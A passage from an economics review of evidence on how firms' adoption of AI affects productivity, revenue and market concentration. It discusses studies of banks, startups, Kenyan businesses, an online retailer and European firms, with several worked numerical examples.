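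The median bank in the sample had $5.8 billion in assets. With average profitability, it would have about $650 million of its owners' capital and earn $70 million a year, so the estimated effect would cost it $28 million. If it employed 1,000 people, that would be $28,000 per employee, ten times what a firm had to spend on AI per employee to be in the top tenth of the Atlanta Fed's 2026 survey. A bank could also lose money through disruption, but few banks would have reorganised enough of their business around chatbots in 2023 to lose that much.

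The estimate also rests on very few banks. Most of the 809 lacked complete data or did not fit the comparison, which left ten adopters and 36 banks that never mentioned AI. Kikuchi weighted the 36 so that together they resembled the adopters before 2023. A bad year at two or three of the ten adopters could change the result substantially. Bad years were common, since several American banks failed in the spring of 2023 and high interest rates hurt many others.

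Mentioning AI is also a poor measure of using it. The list of terms included "digital transformation" and "robo-advisor", and a bank that wrote only about its plans could count as an adopter.

Kikuchi's own quarterly estimates give the strongest reason to doubt that AI caused the fall in adopters' profits. Adopters' return on equity was already 3.1 points below that of the comparison banks in the quarter before they first mentioned AI, and then it improved. If AI had caused the fall, profits should have dropped only after adoption. Kikuchi suggests that banks were paying to prepare for AI. But all ten adopters first mentioned AI in 2023, so at least some of the earlier weakness probably came before ChatGPT existed.

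The estimated fall was 517 basis points at smaller banks and 129 at larger ones. Kikuchi predicted that large banks would suffer more because their old computer systems are more complicated, and explains the opposite result by their ability to spread costs over more business. Either could be true, but a sample of six small adopters and four large ones is too small to tell. The study is weaker evidence that AI damages banks than that stronger banks talk about AI.

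### What a dip means for a rival that waits

A rival that waits to adopt AI only delays the dip in productivity, unless it finds an easier way to adopt. Suppose AI lowers a firm's productivity by 2% in each of the first two years of use, has no effect in the third, and raises it by 2% in the fourth and 4% from then on. Firm A adopts in year 1, and firm B adopts in year 4 and goes through the same stages.

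| Year | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2% | 0% | −2 points |
| 2 | −2% | 0% | −2 points |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | None |
| 4 | +2% | −2% | 4 points |
| 5 | +4% | −2% | 6 points |
| 6 | +4% | 0% | 4 points |
| 7 | +4% | +2% | 2 points |
| 8 | +4% | +4% | None |

A researcher who stopped measuring in year 2 would conclude that AI had set A back. One who stopped in year 5 would see A with a large and growing lead, even though B had adopted comparable AI. Both would be wrong about the final outcome, so a test of lasting divergence has to continue until the slower firm has recovered from its own dip.

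In this example, B's delay leaves it with a total gain of 2 points over the eight years, compared with 14 for A. But if B can buy a finished process from a vendor, or hire people who learned from A's mistakes, it may go straight to +4% in year 4. B would then gain 20 points in total, more than A. So waiting makes sense when a firm can easily buy the early adopter's experience, but not when it has to make the mistakes itself.

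The dip may be small for firms that use chatbots lightly. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives reported using AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Such light use is unlikely to disrupt a firm much, but the firm is also unlikely to learn anything from it that a rival couldn't learn quickly.

Waiting to adopt AI seems to have done older manufacturers little harm up to 2021. A 25-year-old firm that used more AI lost about 2% of its productivity by 2017 and had regained only a fraction of that four years later, so a similar firm that waited was probably still slightly ahead. A ten-year-old competitor was a bigger threat to the firm that waited, because it could adopt the same AI without giving up decades of useful routines.

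## What happens when help with AI is given to firms at random?

Random assignment largely avoids selection bias, and three research teams have used it to measure how AI affects a business's customers, sales or profit.

### Same tools, different workshops

The largest gains appear in *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), an experiment on 515 startups in an online programme at the business school INSEAD. According to *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, a summary of the paper, every startup received about $25,000 of credits and tools from suppliers such as OpenAI and Google Cloud, plus a three-hour technical class every week. The experiment randomised only the content of a separate one-hour workshop. The 260 startups in the control group studied standard topics such as how to describe an ideal customer, while the other 255 studied companies that had reorganised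 their work around AI.

One of those companies was FazeShift, which automates the handling of unpaid invoices. *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes the usual process as eight steps, with clerks copying figures between spreadsheets, accounting software and a bank's website. A clerk who writes reminder emails faster still has to do all that copying. FazeShift had AI run the whole process and left the exceptions to people.

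Kim and her co-authors use the term "mapping problem" for the difficulty of discovering "where and how AI creates value within a firm's production process". Managers tend to start with whatever task is in front of them, which can bring only a tiny gain. Suppose an insurer's claims pass through ten steps that take a day each. If AI doubles the speed of one step, a claim takes 9.5 days instead of ten, a saving of 5%. If the next clerk has a backlog, the faster step saves no time. A bigger saving requires changing several steps together, and the insurer could hand any of 1,023 combinations of the ten steps to AI.

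The workshops helped founders find more uses for AI. Treated startups reported 8.8 uses on average, 44% more than the control group's 6.1. The extra uses were mostly in product development and strategy, while both groups used AI about equally for research and drafting. Treated startups also completed 12% more tasks, were 11 percentage points (18%) more likely to gain paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their founders wanted no more staff than the control group did and thought they needed about $220,000 (39.5%) less outside investment, though this figure doesn't measure what they raised.

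Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, concluded that companies with AI at their core will outcompete those without it. The control group in this experiment had the same AI and used it too, so the experiment instead tested whether firms with identical tools can end up performing very differently, and they did. This supports Brown and Hagel's reply to Carr that the gains come from new practices, not the technology itself. But founders learned these practices in an hour a week, so rivals might learn them just as quickly.

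### Where the extra revenue came from

The revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so the most successful startups produced most of the increase, while many others earned nothing. *The Mapping Problem*, a commentary on the paper, cites a chart in which 48.1% of control startups and 46.6% of treated ones had revenue. The chart probably describes the end of the programme, since only about a third had revenue at the start. If so, the workshops didn't raise the share of startups that earned money. That seems inconsistent with the increase in paying customers, unless some of those customers had signed up but not yet paid.

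A few companies can move the average. In an invented example of 100 startups, 50 earn nothing, 40 earn $1,000 each and ten earn $20,000 each, for a total of $240,000. If the top ten earn $41,600 each instead, total revenue is 1.9 times as high, although the other 90 have gained nothing. Three lucky contracts worth $72,000 each would raise the total by the same amount. The real amounts could be just as small. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, highlights a startup whose revenue went from nothing to $40,000 during the programme.

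Three lucky contracts probably don't explain the real result. The 90th percentile of the treated group is the revenue of roughly the 26th most successful startup, which a windfall at the top three can't change. The researchers also planned to cap extreme values. Still, the gain depends mainly on about 25 startups in each group, so the true ratio could be well below or well above 1.9.

The paper also estimates that each additional use of AI raised revenue by about 26%. This is not separate evidence, because 2.7 extra uses at 26% each compound to almost exactly 1.9. The estimate is also valid only if the workshops raised revenue solely by increasing the number of uses, and they may have helped in other ways. For example, one case study described a company that sold its service first and put off raising money.

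*AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), the plan that the researchers registered as the programme began, listed its main outcomes as the number of AI uses, an index of progress and survival six months after the programme. Revenue was a secondary outcome, one of several financial measures, and the more measures researchers examine, the more likely one is to show a large difference by chance. This is another reason to trust the rise in AI uses more than the revenue result. The March 2026 paper came too early to report survival.

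The workshops widened the spread of the startups' results and opened a gap between the treated and control groups, but they don't seem to have favoured startups that were already ahead. *The Mapping Problem* reports no larger gains for startups with more early success or with technical founders. The effect on winning customers was stronger among startups that had no customers at the start.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

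In Kenya, by contrast, AI seems to have widened the gap between businesses that were already doing well and those that weren't. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave 322 owners access to a WhatsApp adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave another 318 owners links to business training guides. The owners were 26 years old on average, and many sold food, clothes or farm produce. Most had been in business for at least a year when the study began in 2023, so they were incumbents, though very small ones.

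The researchers combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index, and split the businesses by whether they were above or below the median before the adviser arrived. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the adviser made no difference. The p-values below are adjusted because the researchers tested several effects at once.

| Businesses | Effect of the adviser | p-value |
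|---|---|---|
| All | No clear effect | 0.32 |
| Weaker half | Nearly 10% worse | 0.02 |
| Stronger half | Over 15% better | 0.09 |

The harm to weaker businesses is better established than the benefit to stronger ones. The difference between the two effects is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). If the estimates are taken at face value, a business that started with twice the revenue of a weaker one would end up with about 2.6 times as much.

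Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, so Otis and colleagues trace the difference to which suggestions the owners carried out. The adviser offered three to five suggestions at a time. The study's online appendix shows that weaker businesses with the adviser turned more often to discounts and advertising. Discounts can be expensive. The average business in the study kept about 48% of its revenue as profit, so if it cut every price by 10% and its costs rose in proportion to the number of items sold, it would have to sell about 26% more items to earn the same profit.

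Stronger owners seem to have picked suggestions that suited their own business. One found an alternative power source for blackouts, and another began selling broiler chickens and chick feed.

Discounts and advertising can't be the whole explanation, though. Among weaker businesses without the adviser, 41% mentioned one or the other when describing recent changes, and the adviser raised this to about 53%. But 55% of stronger businesses without the adviser mentioned them. Either the same tactics do more harm to a weak business, or weak businesses used them in place of something better.

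In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers describe the owner's judgment as the key factor. The result therefore differs from those of most experiments on individual workers. Imas points out that when workers are given a well-defined task that AI can do, it usually helps the less experienced ones most. The Kenyan owners instead had to decide what to ask the AI and which answers to trust.

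A gap based on judgment could last longer than one based on access to AI, because a rival can't buy the owner's sense of what will work. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and an adviser that checked a shop's margins before suggesting a discount would leave less to the owner's judgment. The startup workshops may have relied less on participants' judgment because the organisers had already chosen examples that worked.

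### Seven tests at one retailer

How much a firm gains also depends on what it was doing before. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied seven uses of AI at a large cross-border online retailer. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the company randomly assigned customers, or in one case products, to either its existing process or a version with generative AI. Detailed sales data exist for five of the tests. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval that the researchers' standard errors imply.

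| Use of AI | Existing process | Change in sales | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | Automatic message that no help was available | +16.3% | 5.0% to 27.6% |
| Interpreting searches | Basic translation | +2.9% | 0.1% to 5.7% |
| Product descriptions | Human text, often little or none | +2.1% | 0.4% to 3.8% |
| Marketing messages | Standard messages by staff | +1.6% | −4.8% to 8.0% |
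| Titles for Google adverts | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% | −12.3% to 3.3% |

The same technical team built all of these tools, so Fang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to what the AI replaced. The chatbot had the easiest comparison because it replaced a message saying that nobody was available, and almost any answer is better than that. In a further test, the chatbot performed about as well as human agents. Sellers' advert titles were harder to improve on because they already contained the words shoppers search for. The AI had no special training in advertising and tended to leave those words out.

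The chatbot results suggest that AI can narrow the gap between two competitors while raising sales at both. Suppose retailer R has staff who answer questions before a purchase and retailer S has none. In further tests, AI backed by human agents raised sales by 25% compared with no service, and by 11.5% compared with human agents alone. This implies that R's sales are about 12% higher than S's before either uses AI. If both then add the chatbot and R's staff take over the harder questions, R's sales are 25% above the no-service level and S's are 16% above it, so R's lead shrinks to about 7%. These numbers are rough, partly because the 11.5% estimate is only borderline significant.

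A large retailer has a different advantage, the ability to find out what works. This retailer used 4.8 million customers to detect the 2.1% gain from product descriptions. A rival that ran the same test on 48,000 customers would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, so it couldn't tell a useful tool from a harmful one. A company this big can use testing to solve the mapping problem. It went from a handful of AI applications in 2023 to more than 60 by 2025. A small shop would have to rely on a vendor that runs such tests for all its clients.

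Two of the researchers consulted for the retailer during the project, and a third was its employee. Managers also chose to test the uses that looked most promising, so the average result probably overstates what AI would do for the company's other work.

### From a short trial to a lasting gap

The startup results cover about ten weeks, the Kenyan owners had the adviser for roughly two months before the last survey, and the retailer's sales tests lasted between one day and two months. Gaps appeared, but none of the experiments ran long enough to show whether the gaps would last.

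The results may not carry over to large incumbents either. The median startup had a team of four, who could easily agree to change how they worked. An insurer with 10,000 employees has many more places where AI might help, so it could gain more from learning where to use it. But it also has more departments that must agree, and older manufacturers lost productivity when they tried to fit AI into established routines. The retailer was large, but its tests added AI to one process at a time and didn't reorganise the company.

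Nobody measured what competitors lost. AI raised the retailer's sales by turning more visitors into buyers, while the amount each buyer spent hardly changed. Some of those buyers would otherwise have bought the same thing on another site. If every site had a similar chatbot, that part of the gain would disappear. Fang and colleagues accept that adoption across the industry could offset the effects they found.

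The knowledge that set the treated startups apart is also easy to pass on. The paper is dated 30 March 2026, and by 6 April Clark's newsletter had described all four main case studies. Using that knowledge can be harder. A firm that reads about FazeShift would still have to rebuild, say, its claims department, and the Kenyan owners made very different use of similar advice. A follow-up could test whether access to the knowledge or the ability to use it matters more, by giving the control startups the same workshops and checking for a few years whether they catch up.

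## Does it matter whether a firm builds its AI or buys it?

A firm can usually build part of its AI and buy the rest. An insurer, for example, can rent a vendor's model and write its own software around it. It can also build more itself by taking an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and training it further on its own claims data.

| Option | Main costs | What a rival can copy | When vendors release a better model |
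|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor tool as sold | Subscription or fee per use | All of it, by subscribing | The vendor updates the tool for every customer |
| Vendor tool connected to the firm's data | The same fee, plus cleaning and linking records | The tool, but not the records | The vendor updates the tool, and the firm rechecks the links |
| Vendor model inside the firm's own software | Engineers, plus a fee each time the model runs | The model, but not the software or work processes | The firm tests the new model and switches |
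| Adapted open-weight model | Engineers, computers and training examples | The original model, but not the adaptation | The firm repeats the adaptation on a newer model |
| Model trained in-house | Researchers, data and a lot of computing | Nothing directly, but a rival can hire the staff or imitate the results | The firm retrains its model or falls behind |

KPMG's assistant is a vendor tool from SAP, connected to 200,000 pages of the firm's project notes. Only the last two options give a firm a proprietary model. A firm that puts a rented model inside its own software can still have proprietary AI, but it owns only what surrounds the model.

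The options in the middle change the earlier comparison between an insurer with 2 million claims a year and one with 200,000. The costs below are invented, and all five options are assumed to do the job equally well.

| Option | Yearly fixed cost | Cost of each extra claim | Average cost, 200,000 claims | Average cost, 2 million claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor tool as sold | None | $8 | $8 | $8 |
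| Vendor tool connected to data | $0.4 million | $8 | $10 | $8.20 |
| Vendor model in own software | $3 million | $2 | $17 | $3.50 |
| Adapted open-weight model | $5 million | $0.50 | $25.50 | $3 |
| Model trained in-house | $12 million | None | $60 | $6 |

The small insurer should buy the finished tool. The large one should adapt an open-weight model, which gives it a cost advantage of $5 a claim. Training its own model would cost twice as much, so it makes sense only if it saves at least $3 more per claim.

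If vendors then halve their prices, the small insurer pays $4 a claim. The large insurer's cheapest option becomes running a vendor's model in its own software at $2.50 a claim, so its advantage shrinks to $1.50. Token prices fell by nearly this much during 2026.

Better vendor models can also make a firm's own model obsolete before it has paid for itself. Suppose an insurer spends $6 million training a model that saves $400,000 a month more than the best model it could buy. It needs 15 months to recover the cost. If a vendor catches up after ten months, the insurer will have recovered only $4 million and lost $2 million, even though its model was better until then.

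How soon a vendor catches up depends on the task. Hoffreumon, Forman and van Zeebroeck (2023), in *Make or buy your artificial intelligence?*, note that firms adopted the finance and accounting parts of packaged business software first, and other parts later or not at all. AI vendors may similarly find it easier to replace an insurer's invoice processing than its claims process. A new language model may write better letters than the insurer's own model on the day it is released. It is less likely to replace a model that predicts fraud from thirty years of the insurer's claims, because it was not trained on those claims.

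### Building and buying together

Hoffreumon and colleagues also examined whether firms choose between building and buying AI or do both. They used an early 2020 telephone survey of European firms, in which 58.3% of those with AI had bought some of it ready-made. Building and buying are complements if doing one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. For example, an insurer with its own AI engineers can better judge vendors' products and adapt them, which makes buying more valuable. But once it has built a good fraud detector, it has little reason to buy another.

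The researchers' model of 3,143 firms' choices has the form

value of doing both = value of buying + value of building + Γ

where a positive Γ means that the two are complements and a negative one that they are substitutes. The last column of the table, calculated from Γ, compares a firm that builds AI with an otherwise identical firm that doesn't.

| Sector | Γ | 94% interval | Odds of also buying AI if the firm builds it |
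|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific and technical | 1.06 | 0.02 to 2.09 | 2.9 times as high |
| Retail and other trade | 1.01 | 0.20 to 1.81 | 2.7 times as high |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 0.74 | −0.33 to 1.80 | 2.1 times as high |
| Manufacturing | 0.65 | −0.02 to 1.29 | 1.9 times as high |
| Information technology | −1.76 | −3.16 to −0.35 | 0.2 times as high |

The evidence that building and buying AI go together is clear only in the scientific sector and in retail. For example, if 10% of retailers that don't build AI buy it, about 23% of otherwise identical retailers that do build it would buy it too. In finance and manufacturing the estimates point the same way, but the intervals include zero. IT firms seem to choose one or the other, perhaps because they can build whatever they would otherwise buy.

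These results describe whole firms, so an insurer that buys a chatbot and builds a fraud detector counts as doing both, even if neither system helps the other. Hoffreumon and colleagues acknowledge that this broad measure makes it easier to find that building and buying are complements.

Some firms may also both build and buy AI simply because their managers like technology. To allow for this, the study used each firm's distance from the nearest leading AI research institution, which should affect how easily it can build AI but not how easily it can buy it. Firms closer to such an institution did seem more likely to build, but the interval for that effect also includes zero, so distance does little to separate the explanations. The study also looked only at what firms chose, not at how well they performed afterwards.

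Czarnitzki and colleagues report that the share of AI users in Germany that relied mainly on AI developed by others rose by ten percentage points between 2019 and 2023, while the share that relied mainly on their own AI hardly changed. The number of firms relying mainly on their own AI still grew, because more firms were using AI.

German firms that built their own AI also differed from buyers in their research and development (R&D). Firms that did R&D continuously were 5.6 percentage points more likely than firms with no innovation to rely mainly on bought AI, 1.9 points more likely to rely mainly on their own, and 3.2 points more likely to combine the two. Buyers were almost five times as common as builders, so relative to the size of each group, R&D predicted building much more strongly than buying, and it predicted combining more strongly still. If firms that combine the two prove more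 productive, their R&D may be part of the reason.

### How productive were French builders and buyers?

The best official data on this come from France. *Artificial intelligence, complementary assets and productivity* (Calvino and Fontanelli, 2023) uses the French statistical office's survey of about 9,000 firms with at least ten employees. In 2018, 9.9% of firms used AI from outside suppliers and 3.2% used AI they had developed themselves. Since 11.4% used either, about 1.7% used both, which is more than half of the firms that used their own AI.

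Builders averaged €92,000 of value added per worker, compared with €63,000 at firms that didn't build AI. Buyers averaged €68,000, compared with €64,000 at firms that didn't buy AI. The table shows how these gaps changed as Calvino and Fontanelli added controls.

| Difference in value added per worker | Buyers | Builders |
|---|---|---|
| Simple averages | 6% higher | 46% higher |
| Same industry, region, size and age group | 5% higher (not significant) | 13% higher |
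| Also similar earlier productivity and digital technology | 2% higher (not significant) | 11% higher |

Most of the builders' lead disappears in the second row, partly because many builders are in the highly productive information and communication sector. The third row accounts for each firm's productivity in 2011, or in its first year if it opened later, and for its computing staff, training, broadband and business software. Builders are still 11% ahead, but the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 23%. The buyers' interval, from about −4% to 8%, overlaps with the builders'. The data suggest that builders were more productive than other firms, but don't establish that building AI works better than buying it.

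Firms that both built and bought AI are counted in both columns. When Calvino and Fontanelli separated them, firms that only bought AI were no more productive than firms without AI. Firms that only built it were about 6% more productive, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Firms that did both were 16% more productive, though even that result is only borderline statistically significant.

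The researchers use this breakdown to address another explanation, that builders look productive because they sell AI to other firms. Firms that only build AI are the most likely to sell it, and they weren't clearly more productive. The argument is reasonable, but some sellers probably also buy AI, and the group that only builds is small.

Calvino and Fontanelli also tried to correct for unmeasured differences between builders and other firms, using each industry's share of computing workers in 2011 to help predict which firms would build. This gave an effect of about 18%, again borderline. That estimate could be too high if industries with many computing workers improved for other reasons after 2011. A later version of the study, *AI Users Are Not All Alike* (Calvino and Fontanelli, 2024), reached the same main conclusion.

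The survey didn't record when each firm adopted AI, so an insurer that improved its management in 2014 and built a fraud detector in 2017 would look as if it had gained from AI. The main results also cover productivity only in 2019, so they can't show whether the builders' lead lasted.

Another study of the same survey suggests why buying AI may not be enough on its own. *Predictive AI and productivity growth dynamics* (Fontanelli, Guerini and colleagues, 2025) found that productivity growth varied 6% to 10% more from year to year at firms that used AI than at other firms. The extra variation appeared only at firms that bought all their AI, and it was smaller where computing engineers and technicians did more of the firm's work. Such staff probably help a firm fit a bought system into its work with fewer setbacks.

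The researchers had to assume that firms using AI in 2018 had used it since 2014, so some of the swings in growth may have come before adoption. They found no difference between the two groups in an earlier period, when hardly any firm could have used such AI. When growth varies more, one good year is weaker evidence of where a buyer stands against its rivals, though more variable growth doesn't mean lower growth.

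In a study of France, Germany, Italy and the UK from 2011 to 2019, reviewed by Czarnitzki and colleagues, AI patenting raised productivity by between 2.1% and 17%, depending on the statistical model. These estimates don't show how much an ordinary firm gains from building AI for its own use, because the range is too wide and a firm may patent AI mainly to sell it.

All this evidence is from before ChatGPT, when a firm that wanted its own AI usually had to train a model. A firm can now rent a capable model and write only the software around it. It is unclear whether managers answering the French survey would call that buying or building. The results for firms that both built and bought AI are probably the most relevant today, because those firms combined outside technology with their own engineers' work.

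### What installed AI products can show

Unlike the French survey, records of installed software show when firms adopted AI. In *AI and Productivity*, Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) counted a US-listed company as an adopter from the date it first installed an AI product at any of its sites. They compared 518 adopters with 2,082 companies that installed no AI product between 2011 and 2021, and with future adopters that had not yet installed one. All the companies had filed at least one patent, and none were banks or insurers.

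The products on the study's list are mostly tools for making AI. TensorFlow and scikit-learn are free software that programmers use to build models, and the list also includes cloud services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon for training and running models. A company that installs TensorFlow still needs its own staff to build a system that can, for example, settle insurance claims. The study is therefore better evidence about building AI with outside tools than about buying finished AI. Some of the "never-adopters" may have used finished AI products that weren't on the list.

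Three years after adoption, adopters filed 19.1% more patents than they would have if they had followed the comparison companies' path. Their total factor productivity (TFP), based on value added, was 8.5% higher after one year, 8.3% after two and 9.7% after three. Operating costs did not clearly change as a share of sales, while R&D spending rose. As in the résumé data from the 2010s, companies that built AI seem to have gained more from new products than from cheaper operations.

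The productivity lead did not fade over those three years. But the comparison companies had not adopted AI, so the result doesn't show how much of the lead would remain once they did. The gains in patents were not clearly larger at big companies, which is some evidence against the idea that only the largest firms can benefit from building their own AI.

The size of these effects is doubtful. Another version of the study by Acharya and colleagues reports an average productivity gain of 5.6%, compared with 8.9% in the 2026 version. When the researchers reweighted the comparison companies to resemble adopters in size, cash and market value relative to assets, the estimated increase in patents fell to 14% and was only borderline significant.

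They also used companies' hiring links to universities strong in AI as an instrumental variable, as Babina and colleagues did. Taken literally, the estimate means that adoption multiplies a company's patents by about 450. No toolkit could have an effect that large, so companies with these links probably file more patents for other reasons too.

In a further test, the researchers randomly picked some companies that had never adopted AI and treated them as if they had. This should have shown no effect, but these companies appeared to file 19% fewer patents after the invented adoption, a statistically significant drop. The drop is as large as the main finding, but in the opposite direction. It could be the result of one unlucky draw, but it may also mean that the study's margins of error are too narrow.

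### Do bought tools succeed twice as often?

*The GenAI Divide*, a widely reported study published by Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab in July 2025, appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that firms do better when they buy. It is best known for the claim that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. According to Fortune (2025), it also found that tools from specialised vendors and partnerships succeeded about 67% of the time, while internal builds succeeded "only one-third as often".

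Project NANDA's own summary gives external partnerships twice the success rate of internal builds, and Serokell's *Beyond the Hype*, a software company's account of the study, puts the rate for internal builds at about 33%. Fortune seems to have mistaken that one-third success rate for a ratio, reporting that internal builds succeed one third as often as partnerships. With partnerships at 67%, that would put internal builds at 22%.

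Serokell explains that success in this comparison meant a tool reached deployment, whether or not it made money. The study's better-known figure uses a much stricter test. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes the finding that only 5% of integrated pilots were "extracting millions in value", while most had no measurable effect on profit or loss. A bought tool could therefore count as a success in the comparison but still fail the stricter test.

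The sample is also small for such a precise comparison. According to Cognetryx, an AI vendor, it consists of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviews with 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders. If the success rates came from one project at each of the 52 organisations, half bought and half built, the 34-point difference would have a margin of error of about 26 points either way.

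Firms may also build systems for harder jobs than the ones they buy tools for. An insurer might well buy a tool that summarises meetings and try to build one that settles claims. Suppose 80% of easy projects and 20% of hard ones reach deployment, whoever develops them. If 78% of bought tools but only 22% of internal builds are for easy jobs, then 67% of bought tools and 33% of internal builds will reach deployment, even though buying doesn't improve any project's chances.

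The conflict with the French results is smaller than it looks because Project NANDA counted partnerships with vendors as external. In a partnership, the firm's own staff may do much of the work of adapting the system. Such a firm may resemble the French firms that both built and bought AI more than those that only bought it.

Even if bought tools are twice as likely to reach deployment, rivals can buy them too. Building internally is riskier. If one in three attempts succeeds, most firms that try will waste their money, but a firm that succeeds will have a tool that two thirds of the rivals who attempt it fail to build. Its lead over those rivals lasts until they succeed on another try or a vendor sells something as good.

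### What "proprietary" might mean at two banks

Fortune reports that many financial firms were building proprietary generative AI systems in 2025, but "proprietary" can mean very different things. For example, two large banks, P and Q, could each announce a proprietary AI platform for business loans and be describing very different systems.

| Layer of the AI stack | Bank P | Bank Q |
|---|---|---|
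| Model | Rented from a vendor | Open-weight model that Q adapted |
| Data | Twenty years of its own loan decisions and repayments | Staff manuals and public company reports |
| Software | Written by its own engineers | Bought from a vendor |
| Work processes | Loan officers see only the cases the system can't settle | Unchanged |

P's system would be harder to copy than Q's, although Q has the stronger claim to a proprietary model. A rival could download the model that Q started from, buy the same software and train the model on similar manuals. To match P, the rival would have to write the software and reorganise its loan department, and it still wouldn't have P's repayment records.

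P does depend on its vendor, which could raise the price once P has built its software around the model. Hoffreumon and colleagues argue that this risk is smaller for ready-made software than for a custom system, because much of what the vendor provides is standard. P can reduce the risk further by regularly testing other vendors' models so it is ready to switch.

If P's profits then grew faster than Q's, the reason might be cheaper deposits or fewer bad loans rather than P's AI. The cost and accuracy of each loan decision would show the AI's effect better than total profit, especially when one bank changes only one layer. If P switched to another vendor's model and kept its lead, the lead probably didn't depend on the first model. If Q then reorganised its loan department and caught up within a year, P's work processes had given it only a temporary advantage.

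## Has AI moved sales towards the largest firms in each industry?

During the 2010s, the US industries that increased their AI hiring most also became more concentrated. Since 2019 that link has almost vanished, according to *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, an incomplete draft that the economists Hamid Firooz, Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu released in August 2026. They measured AI use by the share of an industry's online job adverts in which employers ask for AI skills. They measured concentration using the sales of US-listed companies, in narrowly defined industries with at least five such companies.

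Their regression uses long differences over each period:

change in log HHI = b × change in AI job share + sector average + controls for starting sales, employment and wages + unexplained remainder

Because the regression includes a sector average, it compares insurance with other parts of finance instead of with mining. It gives more weight to industries that posted more job adverts at the start. The coefficient b is the extra change in log HHI in an industry whose AI job share rose by one standard deviation more than another's.

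| With one standard deviation more growth in AI job adverts | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Log HHI | +0.262 | +0.006 (not significant) |
| Leading company's share of sales | +8.1 points | +0.1 points (not significant) |
| Log markup | +0.052 (borderline) | +0.042 |
| Number of industries | 88 | 86 |

A coefficient of 0.262 means an HHI about 30% higher, which would take an industry from 2,000 to about 2,600. In 2019–2025, the same industry would reach only 2,013. The 95% confidence interval for that period runs from about 7% lower to 9% higher, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop in the estimated effect.

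### What job adverts and sales can't show

Neither figure proves that AI changed concentration, and Firooz and colleagues describe their results as correlations. Suppose two large insurers merge, and the new company is big enough to set up an AI department. Concentration and AI adverts would both rise because of the merger. The near-zero result doesn't rule out an effect of AI either. If AI helped the largest insurers after 2019 while new competitors took customers from them for other reasons, the two effects could cancel out.

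Job adverts may also have become a less reliable measure of which firms use AI, because a firm can now subscribe to a chatbot without hiring anyone. The industry figures weight companies by sales, so they mostly reflect hiring at the largest ones. If small insurers caught up by subscribing to vendor tools, the regression would capture the change in concentration but not the AI use that caused it.

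The sales data leave out private companies too. If a large private insurer took a tenth of every listed insurer's customers, each one's share of the listed insurers' combined sales would stay the same, and so would the measured HHI.

The finding on markups is less secure than the finding on concentration. When the researchers included industries with fewer than five listed companies, the coefficient on log HHI still fell from clearly positive (0.204) to slightly negative (−0.025). But the markup coefficient for 2010–2018 dropped to essentially zero (−0.002), and only the later markup link (0.035) remained.

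### Why concentration might rise and then fall

Firooz and colleagues built a model to explain why the link with concentration might weaken. Its firms differ in productivity, and the more productive ones are larger and charge higher markups. To use AI, a firm must pay a fixed cost, which stands for things like retraining staff and reorganising work. It adopts if

profit with AI − fixed cost > profit without AI

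The fixed cost of using AI rises with a firm's productivity, but the gain from using it rises faster, so every firm above a certain productivity level uses AI and no firm below it does.

When AI gets cheaper, firms that already have it use more of it, cut their costs and win customers. The lower price also lowers the size at which firms adopt AI, so smaller firms adopt it and win some of those customers back. At first, few firms are close to that size, so existing users gain more customers than new adopters win back, and concentration rises. Later, many smaller firms adopt at once, and concentration falls.

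An invented market of five insurers shows the pattern. AI makes an insurer's policies 25% more attractive to customers at first, and 50% more attractive once AI is cheap enough to use throughout the business. Each insurer's market share is its attractiveness divided by the five insurers' total.

| Stage | Largest insurer | Two middle insurers, each | Two small insurers, each | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
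| Nobody uses AI | 40% | 20% | 10% | 2,600 |
| The largest adopts AI | 45% | 18% | 9% | 2,893 |
| The largest uses it throughout | 50% | 17% | 8% | 3,194 |
| The middle two do the same | 43% | 21% | 7% | 2,857 |
| The small two do the same | 40% | 20% | 10% | 2,600 |

The largest insurer gains ten points of market share and then loses them all, because AI in this example helps every insurer equally. If the fixed cost prevents the two small insurers from ever adopting AI, market shares stay as shown in the fourth row. The largest insurer is then no further ahead of the middle two than before AI, but all three have a lasting lead over the small ones.

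A fall in the fixed cost has a different effect, because existing users have already paid it and gain little. Concentration still rises at first in the researchers' model, because the next firms to adopt are also large. The researchers measure concentration by the sales share of the largest 10% of firms. Until a tenth of firms have adopted, every new adopter belongs to that group and adds to its share. When concentration peaks therefore depends partly on the cutoff they chose, although the share of the largest 1% also rises and then falls.

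In both cases, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. It also rises and then falls in a version of the model where firms improve their AI with their own data, which gives large firms an extra advantage. The evidence from Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes that cheaper computing favoured data-rich firms could come from the stage when concentration is still rising.

### Has the US passed the turning point?

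The draft predicts that US concentration will probably fall as more firms adopt AI. The researchers took the current adoption rate to be 18%, based on the Census survey at the start of 2026. Lichtenberg reported a Census figure of 25% for late 2026. Both rates are above 15%, but this supports the prediction less than it seems to.

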